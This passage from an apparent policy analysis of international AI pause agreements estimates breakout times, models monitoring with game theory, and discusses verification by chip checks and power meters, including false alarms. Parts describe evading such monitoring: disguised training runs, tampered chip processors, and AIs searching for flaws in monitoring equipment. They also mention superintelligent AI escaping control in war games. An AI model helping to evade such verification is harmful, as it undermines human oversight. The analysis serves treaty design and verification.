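k^(log₁₀ r)

With k = 6 and r = 30, this comes to a factor of 14. A takeoff that would have lasted 9 months would instead last about 11 years, and an 18-month takeoff would last 21 years. So "more than a decade" follows from the group's published assumptions and is at the short end of what they imply. The calculation leaves out some things that would lengthen the project. A decade is a long life for a chip, and a project that could not replace failed chips would gradually lose computing power. Its staff would also have to keep the project secret throughout.

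Other factors would shorten the breakout time, above all the published research and the expert-level models that Plan A permits. The team replies that monitoring would make it very hard for a covert project to secretly use those models for AI research. It also wants permitted AI to advance mainly through more chips, because a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre.

The most serious doubt about the estimate of a decade is that someone may find algorithms that need much less computing. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argues that open research will probably find a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another thinks this unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress works only at large scale. The Plan A team points out that people have tried to build brain-like AI for a long time without success. That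 is some evidence, but it comes from before AI did much of the searching. By a common rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, the same as one H100. An algorithm as efficient as the brain would therefore let 500,000 hidden chips do the work of half a million people, and the calculation above would no longer apply. The estimate of a decade is best read as assuming no such discovery.

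The team estimates around a 10% chance that a covert project would surpass top human experts, undetected, before 2040. This requires both speed and secrecy, so the chance that the project would be fast enough if nobody looked for it must be higher. The scenario itself gives less than 10% and concludes that a covert project would not be worth attempting. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China might want to sign the deal and cheat anyway, because the deal would slow the Americans even if the covert project failed. That seems a fair point about motives, but it doesn't change the estimate of breakout time.

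In the same comment, the team says it thinks there is about a 50% chance that the deal will dissolve or seriously weaken by that time. This is about five times the probability it gives for a successful covert project.

### Open breakout after years of adding chips

Plan A holds back software but lets hardware grow. In a critique of the plan, Davidson compares the result, usually called a compute overhang, to dry tinder piled up inside a city that has stopped a fire at its gates. While the deal lasts, the extra chips run permitted AI and help researchers make it safer. If the deal ended, the chips' owners could use them for AI research at once.

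The AI Futures Project forecasts that the world's stock of compute will grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude, or about fivefold, a year from 2030. Three years of this growth would multiply the stock by about 100. Another year at the same rate, followed by six years at around 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, would multiply it by roughly 100 again. By 2040 the world would therefore have some 10,000 times the compute it had in 2030.

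Forethought interprets the AI Futures Project's view as being that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, slightly below the project's published best guess of six. At that rate, a hundredfold increase makes it 25 times faster, and a 10,000-fold increase makes it about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

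Software makes this worse. Under Plan A, companies may study new algorithms as long as they publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A state that left the deal could start using all the forbidden algorithms almost immediately. Davidson also expects more and more companies and countries to have enough compute and software for a dangerously fast takeoff through the 2030s. A state that feared one of them might start such a takeoff would have a reason to start its own first.

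The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the two-week one. It applies a rule for one tenfold change in compute to four of them, and the AI Futures Project's published estimate is for a cut in compute, not an increase. Adding chips also doesn't shorten some delays, because many training steps have to happen in sequence and researchers, human or AI, need the result of one experiment before designing the next. Delays that hardly matter in a year-long takeoff could take up most of one that is supposed to last a day. Even so, the 14-hour estimate for 2040 would have to be too low by a factor of 50 for an open breakout to take a month.

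A single country's compute may also grow faster or slower than the world's. In Davidson's figures, the American share falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. American compute would then grow about 4,400-fold and Chinese compute 25,000-fold. By the same rule, an American explosion would be about 350 times faster and a Chinese one about 1,200 times faster. The deal would therefore shorten China's breakout time by a larger factor, though this does not make China's breakout quicker than America's, because China starts from much further back.

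How much the overhang matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. It should most worry people who were fairly unworried about takeoff to begin with. Davidson grants that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the danger would otherwise be 10%, because a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the overhang would remove that bottleneck and cause the explosion the agreement was meant to prevent.

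### Holding compute down and advancing through software

Under Davidson's alternative, which reverses Plan A, governments would ban new data centres and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better software. If compute stayed at its 2030 level, keeping the agreement in place until 2033 would not by itself shorten a takeoff from a year to two weeks, though the permitted software progress would leave a violator with less left to develop.

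An open violator needs no new buildings under Plan A, but under a freeze on compute it would have to build them, which by Finke's figures would take at least four months or so. New sites would therefore help little in the first part of a year-long takeoff, and the violator would also need chips to put in them. At the H100 price above, a year's spending at the peak level of the Apollo programme (about $244 billion today) would buy 5.4 million H100s. That is under 3% of the 200 million chips expected in the world by 2029, so even a national crash programme would add slowly to what the leading countries already had.

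This approach has considerable drawbacks. Software leaks to covert projects much more easily than hardware does, so lengthening open breakout this way shortens covert breakout. To counter this, Davidson suggests better security and a preference for algorithms that work only on very large systems. Scaling up compute may also be the safer way to improve AI, because it lets developers use big models that reason in readable text, while smaller, cleverer models might reason in internal codes that people cannot follow.

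Davidson is unsure which plan is safer but leans towards starting with software, because that choice is easier to reverse. People can build more chips later, but they will be very reluctant to destroy compute once they have thousands of times more of it than before. A version of the AI Futures Project's plan that limits compute is one of the ideas the project would like someone to work out in detail. In the discussion of the project's announcement, one person who worked on the scenario guesses that heavy limits on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if algorithms keep improving.

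The argument for reversibility is persuasive for open breakout but weaker for covert breakout, because nobody can take back a published algorithm or easily dispose of a valuable data centre. The choice depends partly on whether governments fear a secret project more than the end of the agreement. The Plan A team gives the end of the agreement a higher probability.

### Which assumptions move the answer most

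The estimates in the table all start from a takeoff that would last one year for a leading company in 2030, and differ only in how strongly research speed depends on compute. The covert project has 30 times less compute than that company. The open violator has 100 times more compute than the company in 2033 and 10,000 times more in 2040.

| Effect of a tenfold change in compute | Covert project | Open breakout, 2033 | Open breakout, 2040 |
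|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times (Gan's square root) | 5.5 years | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 3.5 times (low end, AI Futures Project) | 6 years | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 times (Forethought's arithmetic) | 11 years | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times (best guess, AI Futures Project) | 14 years | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 times (high end, AI Futures Project) | 22 years | 6 days | 2 hours |

The more AI progress depends on compute, the longer a covert breakout would take and the faster an open one would be. If chips are the main bottleneck, a small hidden project is less worrying, and the end of an agreement that let chips pile up is more worrying. Assuming a weak effect of compute to play down the stockpile and a strong one to dismiss covert projects would be inconsistent. The AI Futures Project says most of its uncertainty about this effect comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now, which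 researchers could measure better without waiting for a treaty.

The length of an ordinary takeoff matters even more for a covert project. Under the group's best guess for the effect of compute, a 9-month takeoff becomes an 11-year covert breakout, and a 3.6-year takeoff becomes a 51-year one. An open breakout in 2040 would be short in either case. By Davidson's arithmetic, even a 15.5-year takeoff, the longest 90th-percentile estimate, would shrink to nine days.

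The estimate also depends on the number of hidden chips. If the thirtyfold shortage corresponds to 500,000 chips, a project with 3 million would have only a fivefold shortage, and the 14 years in the table would fall to three and a half. Both chip counts are consistent with something the AI Futures Project or its supporters have written about the same plan. Governments can reduce the hidden stock, unlike the length of takeoff, and they can do most of that work before an agreement starts, while the sales records are fresh and there are fewer chips to trace.

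## The time available to detect a violation and respond

Nitze's test for arms treaties also applies to AI. Other governments can respond to a violation in time only if the detection delay plus the response time is shorter than the breakout time. If a covert project needs 14 years, governments would be in time even if inspectors took five years to find it and ministers debated the response for another two. They would be too late to counter an open breakout that takes two weeks if they spent ten days confirming the finding and a week acting on it.

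Governments can shorten the detection delay by paying for more monitoring, but breakout time can also shrink while an agreement is in force. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how detection delay and breakout time interact when a leading country and a follower both pause, and how long each would want to keep the agreement.

### Why a paused leader stays ahead longer than its lead

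In Gan's main example, the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead, because copying slows as the gap closes. In a simplified version, the gap is 100 units and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. When the follower starts its secret advance, it moves at about 17 units a month, of which 13 come from copying the leader's past work and the rest from its own research. Once half the gap is closed, copying adds fewer than 7 units a month, and by the end it adds nothing. The follower covers the first half of the gap in just under four months and the second half in a little over eight.

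If u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops, then

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

When u is about 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the lead. Gan started with a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both guesses by the AI Futures Project, and worked backwards to find how much the follower must be copying, so u was not measured. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, copying would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress with a four-month lead, but only 58% with an eight-month lead.

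The leader's extra time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips, even though the capability gap stays the same. With compute doubling every six months, the follower could do its own research twice as fast after one year of pause and four times as fast after two. Copying gets no faster, so the catch-up time falls by a smaller factor, to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

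A fixed deadline for inspectors would therefore go out of date. Suppose the agreement gives them a year to find a violation, which matches the catch-up time on the first day. If the follower starts cheating at month 12, it catches up 8.61 months later, so inspectors who find the project after ten months meet their deadline but are too late. A leader that restarts in time stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In this example, moving that fast takes less than 1% of the leader's compute.

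The decline comes entirely from the new chips, which counts in favour of agreements that freeze hardware along with software, as MIRI's would.

### What each country gains from cooperating

Gan then asks whether two governments that care only about their own interests would keep to the pause. Each values its survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, and they share that control equally unless one breaks out and the other fails to respond. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each government's payoff is the value of what survives minus its costs:

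| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1.0 although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

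Monitoring can change the choice. If inspectors find the violation in time, the rival restarts and the violator gets only the racing payoff of 1.0. If they find it in time with probability q, cheating is worth on average

3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q

This is no better than the 2.5 from cooperating once q reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%. Gan assumes that findings arrive at random at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of at least one within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 findings a month, or an average of one every 31 months. The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32%.

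Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Cooperating is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. The monitoring they need equals this maximum when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9 of the pause.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
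|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In this model, cooperating is barely worth more than racing at month 18. By month 24 the two governments could still deter each other, but they would have to spend so much that they would rather race. The agreement becomes too expensive to keep well before inspectors can no longer find a violation in time.

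### What moves the date

The date of month 18.9 depends on numbers that Gan chose, so how it changes with those numbers is more informative than the date itself. Plan A's final pause lasts five years, more than three times as long as 18.9 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
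| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed (13% in the example) | 8.0 |
| The follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never starts |

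If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the 36-month pause that Gan assumes. After month 31.8, a cheater could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. The length of takeoff hardly matters, since doubling it from 18 to 36 months moves the agreement's end only to month 19.1.

Shared safety research makes cooperation safer without helping a violator. Gan assumes that both countries do as much safety research as the leader, and that the follower returns to its own weaker programme if the agreement fails. Over a 36-month pause, this cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third. Reducing the 10% risk in the payoffs by the same proportion raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months.

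Rivals that are more equal have less time to detect a violation and respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. Halving the price of monitoring would let the agreement start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. If the two countries are also equal in capability, and any lead is enough to dominate, no amount of monitoring deters a violator. An agreement between equals can work only if a violator needs a long lead to dominate. If it needs a six-month lead, the agreement never starts. If it needs nine months, the agreement lasts until month 5.7, and if it needs 12, until month 12.4.

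The United States and China may be closer to equal than the two countries in the main example, where the follower does as much research as it could with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Davidson puts China's compute before any deal at a tenth of America's. By the square-root rule, China would then do research at about 32% of America's speed if it used its chips equally well, and the last date would fall between month 2.5 and month 8. Plan A would narrow the difference further by publishing all research and letting China's compute grow to more than half of America's.

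Monitoring may cost less than Gan assumes, at least for data centres that governments know about. Kokotajlo estimates that verification would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). One component, a device that records traffic between a data centre and the outside world, would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's price upfront, according to Naci Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026). These devices don't help find hidden sites. For a covert project, the cost of a finding is mostly the cost of intelligence work, and doubling spending on spies may not double the number of findings. Gan also leaves out the security a government loses by letting a rival's inspectors into its data centres.

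### Deterring a breakout without preventing it

In Gan's example, a 32% chance of being caught in time deters a government from cheating, because cheating raises its payoff by only 0.7 if it succeeds and lowers it by 1.5 if it fails. But a government that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time. It might cheat because it has misjudged the inspectors, or because its leader likes to gamble or expects to lose office if the pause continues.

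Preventing a breakout takes far more monitoring than deterring one. To keep the chance of success at or below β with a window of w months, the rate of findings must be at least ln(1/β)/w per month. For a 90% chance of finding a violation in time, the level the IAEA aims for where it wants high assurance, governments would need 0.19 findings a month even with a full 12-month window. That is six times what deterrence requires and about three and a half times the most that either country would pay for. Even on the first day, when the window is longest, a breakout would still succeed about half the time if governments spent as much as they were willing to on monitoring.

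Whether deterrence is enough depends on what a successful breakout would do. A government that expects a breakout only to weaken its bargaining position can accept a 68% chance that an attempt would succeed, if it thinks an attempt is unlikely. If it expects that the violator would dominate it permanently, or that the violator would lose control of a superintelligence, it should care much more about attempts that make no sense for the violator. In that case, Gan's price for an agreement is too low.

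### What the model leaves out

In Gan's model, inspectors may miss a violation but never accuse a country that has complied, so the monitoring that the two governments buy cannot break a sound agreement. Allowing for false alarms changes how much monitoring is worth having and when a government should act on what it finds.

The model also assumes that being overtaken is a disaster in itself, although the leader in the main example still reaches the end of takeoff first if it restarts on schedule. A temporary lead might help the follower carry out a cyberattack or force concessions. But if only finishing first matters, this follower's breakout would not be decisive, and the agreement would be much more stable than the dates suggest.

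A breakout by the leader may be the greater danger, but there is little basis for the model's estimate of how long the follower has to respond. Gan assumes 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and a leader wins once it has made as much progress as it would in the first 12 months of a full-speed takeoff, the last date moves earlier, from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

Whether governments would respond at all depends more on the payoffs than on any of this. In the main example, a leader that discovers a violation gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so its threat to restart is believable. Those payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. When Gan uses the risks that the model itself produces, a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time and a kept agreement 2.3% of the time. The leader would then rather let the follower win than join the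 race, so inspections would not deter a follower that knows this. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race safe enough, and by month 10.4 monitoring costs too much. With a racing risk of 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only a few days.

The governments most eager to sign an agreement may therefore be the least willing to respond to a violation by racing, so they need a response that doesn't make the danger worse.

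### Destroying both sides' data centres

Plan A proposes destroying the compute overhang instead of using it to race. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal fails, the world should return to roughly where it was before, which means destroying the data centres built since. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

Under the arrangement Davidson describes, the United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada, so each country could destroy the other's computers without attacking its territory. Each country's chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other. A government that detected a violation would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres. Both countries would keep some chips in "cold storage", beyond the other's reach, in the proportions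 they held before the deal.

Plan A confines chip factories and robots to special economic zones that the rival can destroy, along with the data centres. If the rival could destroy only the data centres, a violator with modern chip factories could soon replace them, and one with billions of robots could soon replace the factories. By the late 2030s, this arrangement would put most of the physical economy at risk.

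One attraction of the scheme is that a government cannot use it without losing its own computers. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, observes in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that it would let any of a few powers bring about a "global compute winter", but not cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves. He considers this a big improvement on other kinds of pause button. Kyle Corbitt, another reader quoted there, doubts the choice of sites. He cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country because it would make a soft target for the United States. The post argues that they would agree if the money were good enough. Money may persuade them to accept the data centres, but it seems less likely to persuade them to accept the risk of being bombed.

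### Finding a violation within hours

Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation fast enough. If it took them several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over. Even if it were only half finished, the violator could copy its new models and methods to a safe place just before being bombed, and start the race to rebuild with a large advantage. The violator could also use millions of expert-level AIs to search for flaws in the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse such work, but concedes that this is awkward because the people who improve the equipment have to look for the same flaws.

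Checks built into the chips might reduce the delay from months to hours. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small extra processor, sealed in with each AI chip, that can prove to outsiders what the chip has done and limit what it may do next. Inspectors could receive these proofs every hour instead of waiting for their next visit. If the chip also needs regular permission to keep running, withholding permission stops it without any bombing. A violator would then have only the time between checks, plus the other side's reaction time.

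Suppose that comes to three hours. A violator that needed two weeks to break out would have used less than 1% of its time. One that needed 14 hours would have used about a fifth of its time but made rather less than a fifth of the progress, since progress is slowest at the start. Near-real-time checks could therefore easily satisfy the timing condition in 2033, and perhaps still satisfy it in 2040, when no system of periodic inspections could.

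This works only on chips that carry the extra processor, and only while that processor reports accurately. A covert project would use other chips, and a state planning an open breakout would first try to corrupt the processors in its own chips. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample of perhaps one new device in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The chance would be almost 100% for 10,000 chips and about 10% for 100. The test would be good at exposing preparations for a large breakout, which needs many chips, but poor at stopping the theft of a model, since one corrupted chip may be enough to smuggle it out.

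Rivals would also have to trust the design. One solution is to fit two processors, one made by each side, and lock the chip whenever their outputs disagree. Whoever hid a flaw in one processor would then be unable to exploit it. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which governments could afford. However, the chip would sometimes lock because a part had failed.

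### Whether a government would carry out the threat

After detecting a violation, governments would still have to destroy the data centres, and Davidson thinks a prepared violator could delay this for days. It might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips. It could also disrupt the other side's forces and fly in troops to defend the sites. Banning each country's military from the region around its own data centres would make this harder. A third power that could also break out would complicate the arrangement. If Europe's data centres were split between sites near the United States and sites near China, the United States could not destroy them all by itself. It would have to rely on China to destroy the rest, and China and Europe could instead break out together.

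Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy the data centres would decide not to. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because Russia would strike back. The same caution would work against Plan A, because China would leave American data centres standing to avoid losing its own. The economic loss would be certain, immediate and enormous. Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and companies would fight far harder against the destruction of most of the economy. Presidents change, and public support for the pause may fade. If a government deliberated for a few days, the violator might already have won by the time it decided.

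Carrying out the threat would not help China win the race. In Davidson's figures for 2040, China has a bit more than half as much compute as the United States while the data centres are intact, but only a tenth as much when both countries have only their cold storage left.

However, the race would also be much slower. With compute back at its level before the deal, an intelligence explosion that would have taken 14 hours might again take about a year, during which China could negotiate, sabotage the American project or build more chips. If China expects to lose a race that the violator has nearly won, a race with months left looks better, even with a poorer share of the compute. The slower race is less attractive if the violator has already escaped with its new models.

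Davidson says the threat depends on both governments staying convinced that a fast intelligence explosion would probably escape human control. In the full interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives them other reasons to want to stop one. Kokotajlo argues that a country without superintelligence should be terrified of a rival that has it, even if the rival controls it perfectly, and that this fear could start a world war. These are good reasons for a government to want the violator stopped, but they don't show that it would destroy its own economy to do so. Kokotajlo also expects the agreement to involve hundreds of officials on each side who talk constantly, as American and Soviet staffs did during the Second World War. People who speak every day might recognise a violation sooner than governments that meet once a year.

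The AI Futures Project's war games offer a little evidence. Kokotajlo says that in about 100 games, the players representing the United States and China have quite often agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. The players had no real economies at stake, so real governments might well be slower.

Davidson suggests that as the stock of chips grows, governments could remove the hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for a human to approve. A violator could no longer hope that its rival would hesitate, but nobody could call off an attack triggered by a faulty sensor.

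## Weighing a false alarm against a missed violation

Governments that monitor an agreement can miss a violation, or find it too late for a response to work, and they can also accuse a state that was complying. Nitze's test covers only missed violations, and so does Gan's model, in which every finding is true. The less evidence a government requires before declaring a breach, the fewer violations it will miss, but the more false accusations it will make. A sensible rule lies between acting on any suspicion and waiting for a confession, depending on how good the evidence is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

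### Why reducing one error increases the other

Uranium accounting is a simple example. Inspectors compare the amount of uranium a plant should hold with the amount they measure. Every measurement has some error, so the two figures never match exactly, and the inspectors must choose how large a gap should count as an alarm. Suppose their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8.5 kg, and a cheating state would take 25 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity.

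| Gap that triggers an alarm | False alarms when nothing is missing | Missed diversions of 25 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 7 kg | 20% | 2% |
| 11 kg | 10% | 5% |
| 14 kg | 5% | 10% |
| 20 kg | 1% | 27% |
| 26 kg | 0.1% | 56% |

Moving the line makes one error less common and the other more common. To reduce both, the inspectors need better measurements. If they halved their measurement error and kept the line at 14 kg, they would raise a false alarm about once in 2,000 checks and miss about one diversion in 200.

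The same thing happens with AI. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, built a program that uses the current flowing into a chip to identify whether the chip is training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested two versions of it on new recordings. The version that was trained on examples of disguised training caught all three hidden training runs, but it also labelled as training every recording of a chip reading users' prompts, which is permitted work. The other version, which had not been trained on such examples, mislabelled only 2.4% of the permitted recordings but completely missed the best-hidden run.

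### The probability at which to act

Let p be the probability that the rival is violating the agreement, given everything a government knows. Let L_F be the loss from responding to a rival that was complying, and L_M the loss from failing to respond to a real violation. Responding then costs (1 − p) × L_F on average, and waiting costs p × L_M. Responding is the better choice when

p > L_F / (L_F + L_M)

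The action threshold is the probability of a violation above which acting is expected to do less harm than not acting. It is 50% if a false alarm and a missed violation are equally harmful, and 10% if a missed violation is nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

The payoffs in Gan's example give values for the two losses, although Gan does not use them this way. Suppose a government that has paused receives an alarm and must decide whether to restart. If its rival is complying, restarting turns an agreement worth 2.5 into a race worth 1.0, so L_F is 1.5. (This assumes that the rival notices and restarts too.) If the rival is cheating, waiting gives the government 0.6 instead of the 1.0 it would get from racing, so L_M is 0.4. The threshold is 1.5/1.9, or about 79%, so a government with these values should keep waiting even if it thinks there is a 75% chance of a violation.

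The threshold is so high because, in Gan's example, losing to the rival is only slightly worse than racing. If waiting while the rival advances were worth −3 instead of 0.6, L_M would be 4 and the threshold would fall to about 27%. But a government that chose −3 would have to think the rival's victory far worse than an AI catastrophe. Gan assumes a catastrophe leaves a country with only the costs it has already paid, which are −0.2 for a country that waited. If a government thought the two outcomes equally bad, its threshold would be 56%.

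L_M counts only the loss that a response would prevent. If restarting worked only half the time, L_M would be halved and the 27% threshold would rise to 43%. With the catastrophe risks that Gan's model produces, joining the race is worse than losing it for about the first six months of the pause, so L_M is negative during those months and no amount of evidence justifies a restart.

### What a single alarm shows

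A test can be right most of the time and still produce alarms that are wrong more often than right. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating. It has a test that catches 90% of violations and gives false alarms in 5% of compliant cases, the rates the IAEA plans for when it wants high assurance. In 2,000 such cases there would be 100 violations, which would set off 90 alarms, and 1,900 compliant cases, which would set off 95. Only 90 of the 185 alarms, or 49%, would be real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of rates:

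probability after an alarm = (prior × detection rate) / (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

The prior, meaning the probability before the test, is 5% here. An alarm that raises the probability to 49% would justify a restart for the government with a threshold of 27%, but not for those with thresholds of 56% or 79%.

Odds are easier to work with when there is more than one test. An alarm is 18 times as likely from a violator as from a complying state (90% against 5%), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 18. The odds start at 1 to 19 and become 18 to 19 after one alarm. A second alarm makes them about 17 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the second test finds nothing, the probability falls to 9%. Either result would be enough for all three governments to reach a decision.

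Raising the alarm threshold can partly replace a second test. With a threshold of 20 kg in the uranium example, inspectors would catch only 73% of diversions, but one alarm would raise the probability of a diversion from 5% to 79%. A government that mainly fears false alarms may therefore prefer a higher threshold, even though inspectors would miss more diversions.

The 5% prior has no evidence behind it. No treaty limiting AI has ever been in force, so there is no record of past violations from which to calculate how common they are. Nuclear inspectors at least have a few past cases, such as Iran's secret plant at Fordow. The choice of prior makes a large difference:

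| Prior | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 5% | 49% | 94% |
| 20% | 82% | 99% |

One alarm takes a government past the 79% threshold only if its prior was above 17%, and past the 27% threshold if its prior was above 2%. Two allies could therefore agree about the test and both losses but disagree about whether to act, because one trusted the rival less to begin with.

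### Time for a second test

A long breakout time lets governments test again before they decide. They can spend several months checking a suspicious site if a covert project would take years. If an open breakout takes two weeks, they may have to act on the first alarm or not at all. The government with the 79% threshold would then do nothing, so its monitoring would not protect it. The government with the 27% threshold would restart, and about half of its restarts would be mistakes.

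If a government waits for a second test result, its response may come too late to work. For the government with the 27% threshold, acting on the first alarm gives an average loss of 0.77 on Gan's scale. Waiting for the second test would reduce this to 0.23 if the delay did no harm. Waiting is better as long as the delay would make the response fail in fewer than about 30% of real violations.

These figures assume that the two tests are independent, meaning that a false alarm on one doesn't make a false alarm on the other more likely. Repeated runs of the same test are often not independent. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for training in the power drawn by a whole data centre. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second, and this rhythm shows up on a power meter. Some innocent work, such as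 processing a large batch of queries offline, has a similar rhythm, and so does the circuitry that manages a chip's power. A data centre that does this kind of work every day will cause a false alarm every day.

Suppose that four percentage points of the 5% false-alarm rate come from sites where something innocent always sets off the meter, and one point comes from chance. A second alarm from the same meter then raises the probability of a violation from 49% to 52%. If the tests were independent, it would raise it to 94%.

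Astronomers who search for gravitational waves have a similar problem and keep lists of the rhythms their own instruments produce. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inspectors could keep such a list for each data centre. However, an operator who knew the list could make its training match one of the listed rhythms, so reducing false alarms this way would again increase missed violations.

A different kind of evidence is usually a better second test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A batch of queries that produces a misleading power reading is unlikely to make an engineer report a secret project. Still, sources that look separate may share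 an origin. If an intelligence agency's tip came from an engineer whom inspectors later interviewed, the two reports would both rest on one person's word. Rewards for whistleblowers also create a reason to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report.

### How false alarms accumulate

A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low for one review, but an agreement needs many. With twelve independent reviews a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

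1 − 0.95^12 = 46%

If each monthly review of a data centre has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm at that data centre is 95% over five years, the length of Plan A's final pause. A hundred data centres would produce about 60 false alarms a year.

To keep the chance of a false alarm over a whole year at 5%, inspectors would have to reduce the false alarm rate for each monthly review to 0.43%. In the uranium example, this would lower the share of diversions each review catches from 90% to 62%. If breakout takes long enough for three reviews, together they would still catch 94%, provided that their errors are independent and the gap doesn't close. If there is time for only one, a violator would have a 38% chance of escaping, so inspectors would have to accept more false alarms when breakout time is short.

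Using several verification methods at once catches more violations but also produces more false alarms. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, from satellite images to chips that report their own location, and suggests combining them so that the strengths of some cover the weaknesses of others. It defines a warning as reliable if non-compliance is very likely to trigger it, which sets no limit on false alarms. If ten independent methods each had a 5% false-alarm rate and each caught half of all violations, there would be at least one false alarm about a complying state 40% of the time. Requiring two alarms would cut this to 9% and lower detection only from 99.9% to 98.9%. The requirement works less well with weaker methods. If each caught only 20% of violations, detection would fall from 89% to 62%.

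Continuous monitoring makes false alarms a bigger problem. Kimpson and colleagues examine power readings in five-minute stretches with a 1% false-alarm rate, which would mean about three false alarms a day at every complying site if each flagged stretch raised an alarm. They instead keep a running total that starts at 1 and multiply it after each stretch by a factor that depends on how unusual the reading would be for a complying site. A reading in the most suspicious 1% multiplies the total by at least 5, and a typical one multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm sounds only if the total reaches 1,000. For a complying site the factors average 1, so the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the inspectors watch.

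In simulations of 2,000 complying sites, this method gave three false alarms in a day. It took longer to catch a violator. Against the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried, it caught 44% of training runs within an hour and 87% within a day. That disguise nearly doubled the computing that training required. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if a complying site's readings are independent of one another, so an innocent background load lasting weeks would break it.

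### Fixing the false-alarm rate in advance

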